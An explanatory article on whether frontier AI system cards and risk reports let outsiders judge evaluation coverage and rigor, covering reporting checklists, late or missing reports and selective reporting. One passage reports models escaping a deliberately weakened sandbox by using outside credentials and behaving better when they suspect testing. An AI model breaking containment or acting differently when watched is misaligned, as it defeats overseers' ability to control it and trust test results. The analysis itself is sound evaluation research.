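# Whether Published Frontier AI Evaluation Reports Let Outsiders Judge Their Coverage and Rigor

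## What evaluation reports contain and what it means to judge one

Companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, test each new model before release and publish part of what they find. The tests cover what the model can do, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and how it behaves when given tasks. An *evaluation report* is any document in which a developer publishes such results, whatever the developer calls it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish these reports with their major releases, partly by choice and partly because some laws now require a public account. Most outsiders have little else to go on. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, called transparency in the field "quite poor overall right now" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

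A 2025 blog post, *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, traces evaluation reports to Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who wanted a standardized summary of a machine-learning model's architecture, training data, known limits and performance, much like a nutrition label. According to the post, developers of leading models have since dropped much of the technical description under competitive pressure and replaced it with safety testing.

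### Frameworks, cards and risk reports

Developers test their models under a *safety framework*, a published statement of which capabilities would require which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Each contains *risk thresholds*, levels of capability or risk at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or halt. OpenAI's thresholds are High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and devise new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without anyone guiding each step. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses two levels, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

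A *system card*, which some developers call a *model card*, is the evaluation report released with a model or model family. Google DeepMind publishes a short model card and puts most of the safety testing in a separate document, such as its November 2025 framework report on Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI collects its cards on its *Deployment safety* website, along with addenda for later variants and cards for image and voice products.

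A *risk report* is a periodic document in which a developer draws on several system cards to argue how much risk its models pose overall. Under the policy described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company publishes risk reports regularly. If it then releases a model "significantly more capable" than those the last report covered, it must explain, in the system card or elsewhere, how the new model changes the analysis.

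The reasoning behind a risk rating is spread over several documents. In June 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, as "very low". It raised the rating to "low" for Claude Fable 5.1, citing its August 2026 Risk Report, which attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, repeats the "low" rating in its summary and refers readers to the same report for the basis.

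The documents also change after publication. Anthropic issued a card on 9 June whose summary gave alignment risk as "low" while the body gave it as "very low", and corrected the summary on 25 June. OpenAI (2026) revised health scores in its GPT-6 Astra card after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation, and later added appendices on other products. Anyone who cites a figure from a card should note the card's version.

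### One card from front to back

The card that Anthropic corrected, its 319-page *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, is a fair example of the longest evaluation reports. It describes one underlying model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to vetted partners.

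The document opens with a two-page executive summary of the company's conclusions. The company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judges that it falls short of CB-2, though it calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The sections on particular risks end with intermediate conclusions, and the document ends with appendices rather than a closing argument.

The report has an introduction, then 42 pages of tests tied to the Responsible Scaling Policy, then 12 pages on cybersecurity. Most of this consists of *dangerous-capability evaluations*, tests of whether a model could help cause severe harm. The chemical and biological part takes 16 pages and includes both trials with human participants and automated tests. A developer can use a low score on these tests as a *rule-out result*, evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Tests reach *saturation*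 once models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between models or rule anything out.

Safeguard tests come next. They measure whether protections hold when someone tries to get past them. Anthropic reports how often the model complied with harmful requests, how often it refused harmless ones, and how well it resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. These sections fill 29 pages. The cybersecurity section contains further tests of the cyber safeguards, including a bug bounty that paid outsiders to break them.

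The alignment assessment is by far the longest part, at 119 pages. An *alignment evaluation* tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it deceives its users or exceeds its instructions. Anthropic drew on reports from staff who had used the model, automated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and analysis of the model's internal activity. A test in which no harmful behavior appears gives a *null result*. A null result is less reassuring if the model has *evaluation awareness*, meaning it recognizes that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would elsewhere.

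A later Anthropic release shows how the two interact. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The percentages alone cannot show how much of the drop would carry over to real use.

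The rest of the June card is mostly 34 pages on model welfare (whether the model has experiences that matter morally) and 56 pages of capability benchmarks (standard tests of skills such as coding, mathematics and office work). Customers can use the benchmarks to see what they are buying. Benchmarks also bear on risk indirectly, as a sign of how much general ability has changed.

Testing by the developer is *first-party evaluation*, and testing by an outside body is *third-party evaluation*. The June card spreads third-party evaluation across several sections rather than giving it a single chapter. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, appears in the part on automated AI research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, appears under cyber capability, safeguard robustness, alignment, and how well people can monitor the model's written reasoning.

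OpenAI covers similar topics in a different order. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts with refusals, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) and health advice, and reaches the framework's thresholds only in the tenth section. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the threshold assessment comes near the front, and OpenAI sorts many of the tests by the decision they inform. Some headings cover evaluations used to assess High or Critical capability, and others cover "additional informational assessments". Anthropic likewise groups its automated biology tests under CB-1 and CB-2. This sorting is useful to a regulator because it identifies the results that the developer says it relied on. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement and in biology and chemistry, according to the card as quoted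 by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### What length hides

Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the major model cards in his newsletter thezvi, welcomed the longer document but found it frustrating because it often gave scores he had no way to interpret. He also objected that Google switched between earlier Gemini models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. The model card reported that results from red-teaming, in which testers attack the model as an adversary would, "satisfied required launch thresholds", without specifying those thresholds.

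Page counts don't measure coverage or rigor. *Coverage* is how much of the relevant risk the reported tests address. *Rigor* is how well a developer designed, ran and analyzed a test, so that its result can support the conclusion drawn from it. The June card's 16 pages on chemical and biological weapons make up a twentieth of the document, less than half of what model welfare received. Ten more coding benchmarks would lengthen the card without improving its coverage of weapons risk. A paragraph on how many attempts the model had, and with which tools, can be more useful for judging rigor than thirty pages of bar charts. Brevity does provide some information, since nobody can describe a large testing program in a few pages, but length is no assurance of good coverage or rigor.

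Coverage and rigor also vary independently. A developer might run one rigorous biology trial but never test whether its model can manipulate people. Another might run forty quick tests that cover every risk on its list but don't support a firm conclusion about any of them.

People who discuss evaluation reports often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the testing was good, whether the report describes it fully, and whether the model is safe. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before release, although under the reporting standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more, as NPR reported. That frank disclosure lets outsiders see how constrained the testing was. Google's tests of Argon may have been excellent, but Mowshowitz complains that he often could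 not tell from the report what its scores meant.

Judging whether a model is safe is a further step beyond judging how well it was tested. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview at length, published a detailed account, and reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The company therefore withheld it from general release. A developer that tests carelessly may have a harmless model and not know it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to make results informative beyond the settings in which evaluators tested the model, so even a sound result may not apply elsewhere.

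A regulator who has only the report can judge the report's description of the testing directly, but can judge the testing itself only to the extent that the report describes it. Judging the model requires more evidence, including evidence from after release.

### Two developers and one number

In a hypothetical case, two developers, A and B, test their new models on the same suite of 50 hacking tasks, and both system cards report "12% on a 50-task suite, below our threshold". Developer A spent three weeks testing, gave the model ten attempts at each task, tried several tool set-ups and switched the safeguards off. Developer B spent a day, gave the model one attempt at each task, and used default prompts on the version customers would get.

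They differ mostly in *elicitation*, the effort made to bring out a model's full ability in a test through prompts, tools, training, repeated attempts and compute. The printed line describes none of this. Twelve percent of 50 is six tasks, but for Developer A the figure could mean either six tasks solved at least once in ten tries or 60 successes in 500 attempts.

Suppose A counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds. A's model then failed each of the other 44 tasks ten times. B's model failed 44 tasks only once each, which is much weaker evidence that it cannot solve them. If B's model has a 12% chance of solving any given task on each try, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%, so it would have solved about 36 of the 50 tasks under A's procedure. If instead it always solves the same six tasks and never the others, it would still have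 scored 12%. A reader of B's card cannot tell which is the case, because B's model attempted each task only once.

A few published facts would tell the two assessments apart:

| Fact the card could state | Developer A | Developer B | What a reader learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task, and how they are counted | Ten | One | Whether 12% is near the model's ceiling or only its first try |
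| Prompts and tools | Several tool set-ups | Default prompts | Whether a determined user could easily do better |
| Safeguards during the test | Off | On | Whether failures reflect inability or refusal |
| Time spent | Three weeks | One day | Whether anyone could have found and fixed faults in the set-up |

Real cards supply some of these. In its June card, Anthropic promises to note throughout whether it tested Mythos 5 without safeguards or Fable 5 with them, and to specify when a result comes from a version other than the final model. That information would resolve the third row.

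To judge a claim that a model scored "below our threshold," readers need to know what score would have crossed the threshold, when the developer set that score, and why success on these 50 tasks tracks the harm in question. Published reports do not always make these facts clear. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, thezvi asked what kind of higher number would have triggered the company's second biology threshold.

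Publishing these details would expose thin work more readily than it would prove thorough work. Knowing that B made one attempt with default prompts in one day would show that its 12% cannot serve as a rule-out result. Knowing that A made ten attempts with several tool set-ups and safeguards off would be a good sign, but the tools may have been poor or the tasks far removed from what an attacker would do. B has an obvious reason to omit the details, but readers cannot treat the omission as a warning as long as developers in A's position often omit them too.

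## Reporting checklists and what reports leave blank

Readers could have told Developer A's careful assessment from Developer B's thin one if each developer had published a few facts about attempts, tools and safeguards. Several research groups have drawn up checklists of such facts, and some have checked which of these facts published reports include. STREAM (a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is the checklist written specifically for dangerous-capability evaluations. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025).

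### How STREAM works

Version 1 covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, and each criterion has a minimum standard and a higher standard for full credit. The table shows one example from each group.

| Group | Criteria | Example of a minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | Which scores would count, why, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
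| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the model faced | If it faced only some of them, how many the full test has and how the developer chose |
| Model elicitation | 3 | A list of prompting methods, tools and other aids | How the developer designed the prompts, and the limits on computing time |
| Model performance | 3 | A measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval | How many times the developer ran the test |
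| Baseline performance | 5 | How many people took the test for comparison, and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance |

A report earns one point on a criterion if it meets the full minimum requirement and includes all or most of the rest, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and otherwise nothing. Scorers apply the first five groups of criteria to each test separately and the last group once to the whole report. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by another model, so no single test has to meet more than 23 of the 28.

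McCaslin and colleagues count information only if it appears in the report itself, because they wanted readers to have the evidence in one place. A report loses points if it omits human scores that a benchmark's makers published in their own paper, or if it refers readers to another document for evidence.

The designers let a developer withhold details that could help an attacker, such as methods for getting past safeguards, without losing credit. The developer must state that it gave the details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party must vouch for them in the report. The developer can also publish a sample question with the pathogen's name blacked out. This removes the most obvious excuse for saying nothing about such details, but readers have to rely on the outside party's judgment of what they cannot see.

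McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

STREAM would reveal most of the difference between A and B, because it covers the number of runs, the prompts and tools, and the safeguards in place. It has a criterion for how long staff had to consider the results before release, but none for how long the testing took.

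### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three scorers had helped write the standard. The companies could not have written their reports to meet it, because it did not yet exist. But the sample was favorable, since these were among the most detailed reports of the time, and some other companies had published no report on their flagship model or too little to score.

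For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion independently and recorded the passages they based their judgments on. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where they could and otherwise by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the scores. For lack of time, only one analyst did the initial scoring of the Gemini report, although all three authors reviewed it.

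They found that 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met, eight of them fully, when they took the best example of each from any of the three companies. No report met the other seven even partly. Write-ups of individual tests met far fewer criteria. Those for Google DeepMind's best-documented tests met 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, and those for Anthropic's best met 11 of 23. OpenAI's write-up of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, met 11 of 20, but its write-up of a set of long-form biological risk questions met 8 of 22. The counts for individual tests include criteria that were only partly met.

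Some of the companies' gaps would have been easy to close by following a competitor's example. All three used versions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory experiments. Google DeepMind gave labeled confidence intervals for its results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labeled intervals.

The items that no company supplied are more troubling because they bear most directly on rigor. No company gave a sample question from any of the tests, a full account of its elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have feared helping attackers, revealing commercially valuable methods, or letting test questions leak into training data. They argue that a single redacted question would carry little of that risk, and that a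 developer could show its elicitation methods to an outside party who would vouch for them.

### How a blank changes the reading

OpenAI's virology result shows how much one methodological detail can matter. OpenAI had the models pick a single correct answer to each question. The new model, o3, and the older o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

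SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, which requires identifying every correct answer. This format is much harder, and scores fell to 44% for o3, the new model, and 35% for o1, a gap of nine points.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format, with a score of 59%, may have been saturated. Benchmarks can stop separating models well short of a perfect score. McCaslin and colleagues cite biology benchmarks on which scores leveled off far below 100%, which suggests errors in the questions or answer keys.

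The answer format may not explain all of the difference between the two sets of scores, because OpenAI used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions. OpenAI did name the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI didn't warn that an easier format might hide a real difference between the models. It gave that kind of explanation when it changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

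Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with humans, so readers could see improvement but had no way to tell whether the scores were high. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests, and the difference was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, though, because the experts took a harder format of the test. Even with that caveat, learning that a model has about as much weapons-related knowledge as an expert is very different for a regulator from learning that it improved on the previous Gemini.

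Anthropic reported a score on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, including steps in turning an agent into a weapon, but published no examples. The questions might have tested simple recall or the ability to plan a difficult procedure, and a high score would mean something different in each case.

All of this evidence is more than a year old. The scorers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and the very long cards of 2026 may well do better. However, a brief search in October 2026 found no STREAM scores for any 2026 report.

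The same search found no extension of STREAM beyond chemistry and biology, although McCaslin and colleagues thought it would be relatively straightforward to extend it to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The lack of a cybersecurity extension matters more now that OpenAI has rated a model Critical in that area. Even in biology, STREAM offers only preliminary advice, in an appendix, on trials with human participants, such as those in Anthropic's June 2026 card.

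*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government department ISED, gives broader guidance that applies to AI evaluations of any kind. It says evaluators should at least state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. It also distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. The post is less demanding than STREAM and does not include a scoring rubric or a survey of existing reports.

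### Who did the testing, and with what access

STREAM is mostly about the test itself, while *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances around it. An audit card would record who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. Evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. The card can be a section of a system card rather than a separate document.

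The researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 to see how much of this evaluators already disclosed. Some reports came from developers and others from outside bodies such as METR and the UK's AI institute. Each item scored 0 if it was missing, 1 for minimal reporting and 2 for comprehensive reporting. The overall average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but poorly on access and resources (0.35) and on how the developer had selected and paid the evaluators (0.15).

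Only seven of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' resources, such as their level of model access, computing power or time. Three gave details about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, mostly for people recruited to provide human comparison scores. None explained what would make its results out of date, such as further training of the model. Practice also varied within companies, with four Google DeepMind documents receiving average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

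If a report omits facts such as SecureBio's short time with Astra, a reader might see an outside evaluator's name and assume that the independent check was thorough.

Evaluators who left out such facts rarely broke a rule. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, draft laws, voluntary norms and company policies. Only two required or recommended disclosure of evaluators' access and resources, and eight covered the integrity of the evaluation process.

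Some of the ten experts they interviewed thought that other evaluators were making more use of these reports than policymakers, who have little time and often read them only at a high level. A regulator with little time needs the important facts to be easy to find in a 300-page report.

### What the public record shows at scale

Scoring reports by hand is slow, which is one reason the surveys are small. Two projects with confusingly similar names take other approaches.

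*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short form that developers would display wherever people obtain a model. The form lists the languages and kinds of input tested, then gives each capability or safety result with its benchmark, scoring measure and prompting method. The researchers tried filling it in for three models. Even for OLMo 2, whose makers at the Allen Institute for AI put unusual emphasis on openness, they had to search through other papers to learn how benchmarks were scored. The OLMo team had also reported safety as a single average over six datasets, so readers could not see how the model did on any particular risk.

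The other project, *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), is a database of about 102,000 reported results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its software collects scores from testing tools, leaderboards and community submissions, and adds descriptions of the benchmarks and models from other sources. It then matches different names for the same thing, so that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" share one record. It files each score under a specific benchmark, subset and scoring measure, because two figures both labeled "MATH" may come from different sets of problems.

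The software then flags missing information and disagreements. Among 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on the length of the model's answer was missing from 95.6%, and temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 93.9%. For the median benchmark, 10.7% of the documentation fields were filled in.

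Ghosh and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which both a developer and an outside party had reported on the same model and benchmark. On average, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied 0.0%. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the problem is worse in developers' own reporting. That may be right, but the 0.0% figure should be treated with some caution because software that collects a score from a leaderboard may miss a setting the developer gave deep inside a PDF. It is safer to conclude that these settings rarely accompany the scores.

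The database is still growing, and its figures change. The project's undated live page, Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, reports that 78% of results leave at least one setup item undisclosed. This figure is not directly comparable with 96.5%, so the difference does not establish an improvement.

Independent confirmation was rare, with 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs reported by only one party. Where scores from several organizations could be compared on the same measure, they differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups, or 51.9%. That is a small number of groups, and the project's figure for all pairs reported by more than one party is much lower, at 7.2%. The threshold also doesn't account for chance. In an example from ISED, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so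 another model's score of 87% might not reflect a real difference. Some of the disagreements will come from differences in set-up and some from noise, and it is hard to tell which when the settings are missing.

These findings are weak evidence about private dangerous-capability tests because the database consists mostly of public benchmarks, which anyone with access to the model can run. Very few people could repeat Anthropic's test of 33 bioweapons questions, no matter which settings it published. The database does show that developers and others often don't report simple settings, even when they have no security reason to withhold them.

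### What a completed checklist cannot show

A perfect STREAM score would mean that a developer had described its tests fully. McCaslin and colleagues say the tests could still be "highly flawed", and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Developer B could earn full marks by describing its thin test truthfully and in detail, while Developer A would score lower if it described its far better work in two lines. Audit cards are scored in a similar way, with full marks for review going to evaluators who disclose that nobody reviewed their work and explain why.

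This is a reasonable way to design a reporting standard, since full disclosure lets readers see where the work is thin. But someone still has to read what B disclosed, and a regulator who looked only at the scores would prefer B.

A checklist also cannot establish that the statements in a report are true. Scorers only compare the text with a list of required items, so a developer that claimed ten attempts per task but made only one would still get the point. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that other fields deal with it through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. STREAM's attestations help only with details that a developer chooses to withhold and have an outsider vouch for.

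Some omissions are hard for a scorer to notice. A developer that ran only part of a benchmark is supposed to say so and explain how it picked the questions. If it says nothing, the scorer may assume that the developer ran the whole benchmark and had nothing to explain. McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders will often miss such omissions.

The totals are also crude. A report loses one point for not describing elicitation and the same for not predicting the model's performance over the next few months, although the first omission can make a model's low score useless for ruling out a capability. Two reports with 11 points each may therefore differ greatly in how much a reader can learn from them. A regulator would learn more from looking at which items are blank than from the total.

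If regulators or customers began to reward high scores, developers would also have a reason to write for the checklist. Dhar and colleagues call this "compliance washing", in which a company satisfies a disclosure rule with information that is incomplete, selectively positive or methodologically weak. ISED likewise warns that overly rigid formats may encourage gaming. STREAM's designers tried to make gaming harder by asking concrete questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Such questions should keep vague answers from earning credit, but they protect less against a developer that fully describes its strongest tests and omits the others. STREAM scores the tests that appear in a report, and none of its 28 criteria calls for a list of every test the developer ran.

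## Which tests were run and which are missing

Developers don't publish a list of every test they ran, so readers can't directly tell whether a report leaves one out. Readers can criticize a flawed test if it is reported, for example because it has a small sample or an odd answer format. But they can't distinguish a test the developer ran and left out from one it never ran, and in both cases the remaining results look complete.

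*Selective reporting* means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they showed. It can mislead even if every published number is accurate. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests on a model, each with a 10% chance of producing a worrying result. The chance of at least one worrying result is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the developer publishes only the reassuring results, readers will see a clean record every time. The omission may be honest, since staff who get one worrying result among 20 may conclude that the test was broken, and sometimes they will be right. Medical researchers guard against selective reporting by registering their trials in advance.

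### Missing, late and withheld results in 2025

A developer can leave readers without test results by publishing no report, publishing one late, mentioning tests without giving their results, or never testing for a risk. Outsiders encountered all four problems in 2025.

In April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, a family of models that it said beat some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming, but it published no system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, in a report carried by AllSides (2025), that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". Without a report, readers cannot tell whether a developer skipped the testing or only the write-up. Here they also had to accept OpenAI's classification without seeing the results that might have supported it.

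xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a report. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted the absence on 10 July. A week later the company had not answered questions about whether a card existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. At a summit in Seoul the year before, xAI had joined other developers in committing to disclose models' capabilities and the outcomes of risk assessments. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, so what had looked like a missing report turned out to be one about six weeks late.

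Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late too. On 2 April Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later there was still no card. The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, weeks after the public had begun using the model. One governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). In its opening paragraph, Google promised separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations, "including one coming soon", but removed that sentence from that paragraph when it updated the card on 9 May. A longer report appeared in late June, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

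How late the longer report was depends on which date counts as the release. Fortune put it months after the full version came out. But Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page gives 17 June as the date of general availability, and Google had promised to publish its technical report only after that point. A similar dispute arose over Google's 2023 commitment to the White House to publish reports on significant new models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that some people argued the commitment did not require a report on the day of release. These are reasonable readings of the wording, but they are little help to a regulator, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can do so while it is labeled a preview.

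While outsiders wait for a report, developers sometimes assure them that testing took place. Nolan reported that Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, responded to criticism of the Grok 4 launch by writing that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. His statement is slightly more informative than silence because a named person made the claim, but readers still can't tell what the tests were or how the model did. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, publicly asked which tests xAI had run and "whether they were done properly".

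A report that omits a risk looks the same whether the developer never tested for it or tested and dropped the result. Critics quoted in Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) pointed out that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model announced that February. For models it released in between, outsiders could not tell whether Google had skipped the tests or kept the results private.

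### Major releases in 2026

Developers have since tended to release flagship models with a report. xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April and later a *Grok 4.5 Model Card*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), published in February, covers only that model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, the day the model was released. For the preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a card straight away and promised an updated version for general release, which is roughly what critics had wanted from Google a year earlier.

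It is harder to find out what a developer tested when it releases several variants of a model. Often a variant has no report of its own, so readers have to work out how much of another model's report applies to it.

| Variant released in 2026 | Where the developer reported on it | What a reader learns about the variant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Nowhere; the card covers GPT-5.4 Thinking | Capability benchmarks, but no safety results |
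| Grok 4.20, multi-agent mode | In the same card as the single-agent mode | That one safety assessment covers both modes |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | In the GPT-5.5 card | That GPT-5.5's results usually stand in for it, with separate tests in some areas |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | In the same card as the flagship, Sol | Whether each reaches OpenAI's High threshold in three areas |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August versions | In a card of their own | Results for the changed models, which kept their old names |
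| GPT-6.1 Terra | In an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card | Results to read alongside Astra's |

The release of GPT-5.4 Pro drew the most criticism. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a colleague (2026) argued that it was probably the best system in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research, yet they found no public safety results for it. They had noticed the problem after spending $6,000 mistakenly running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Pro, which also had no system card, scored 78.3% without tools on questions about scientific figures, about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did with tools two months later.

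Commenters then pointed out that OpenAI had explained its approach for earlier models. A Pro version runs the same model as the ordinary version but uses much more computing power on each answer by following several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI had therefore referred readers of its o3-pro announcement to the o3 card and called the ordinary model's results "strong proxies" for the Pro version of GPT-5. Mahajan and the colleague corrected their post but stood by their recommendations.

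The proxy argument is reasonable for many tests. If a model reliably refuses harmful requests, running it several times in parallel may not change the results much. The argument is weakest for dangerous capabilities, where extra computing power can raise scores. OpenAI acknowledged this in its GPT-5 card and tested the Pro version separately in biology, because the ordinary version was already near the High threshold. Readers of the GPT-5.4 card could not tell whether OpenAI had considered separate tests and decided they were unnecessary.

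In two sentences of its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI explained that it generally treats GPT-5.5's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, and that it tests Pro separately where the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. Readers may disagree with this policy, but OpenAI has at least told them what it is.

The earlier omission of GPT-5.4 Pro still made the GPT-5.5 card harder to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT 5.5* that many of the card's dangerous-capability charts compared GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, with GPT-5.5 Pro well ahead. Without GPT-5.4 Pro in the charts, readers could not tell how much of that lead came from a better model and how much from the extra computing power.

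Readers also can't always tell from a model's name which version a report describes. In August OpenAI released changed versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna under the same names but kept the July versions in Codex, its coding product. OpenAI published a new card and labeled the versions by month. Without those labels, a regulator who looked up "GPT-5.6 Sol" could easily have applied the results for one version to the other.

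### What 186 release reports left out

Journalists and bloggers happened to notice the cases described so far. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked for omissions systematically by studying what developers report about seven social impacts, from bias to the treatment of the workers who label data and moderate content.

The researchers compiled a list of models from transparency indexes, leaderboards and other public sources, then searched developers' websites between July and October 2025 for technical reports, cards, blog posts and press releases. They found 186 developer reports published at release. They also collected 248 sources published after release, most of them by outside researchers. Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 in every category: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention such as "we check for X", 2 for a concrete result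 with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret. Two annotators independently scored a subset of 390 items.

Because they scored every report on the same seven categories, Reuel and colleagues could count silences, which no single report would reveal.

| Social impact | Release reports that were silent |
|---|---|
| Working conditions of data labelers and content moderators | 92% |
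| Privacy and data protection | 83% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% |
| Environmental costs | 59% |
| Financial costs | 54% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% |

Half the reports had nothing on sensitive content, even though it was the best-covered category. Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by running their own tests for bias or hate speech, but they can learn little about labor conditions or energy use because only the developer has the underlying information.

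The study also shows tests mentioned without results. Amazon had one model in the dataset, presumably from its Nova family, and scored 1 in four categories and 0 in the other three. Meta had reported on bias in detail for its first two Llama generations but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release, which at the time would have been Llama 4. A score of 1 doesn't prove that a company withheld a result, since a bare statement that a model "can exhibit" bias also earns it, but readers get no result in either case. xAI scored 0 in every category across three models.

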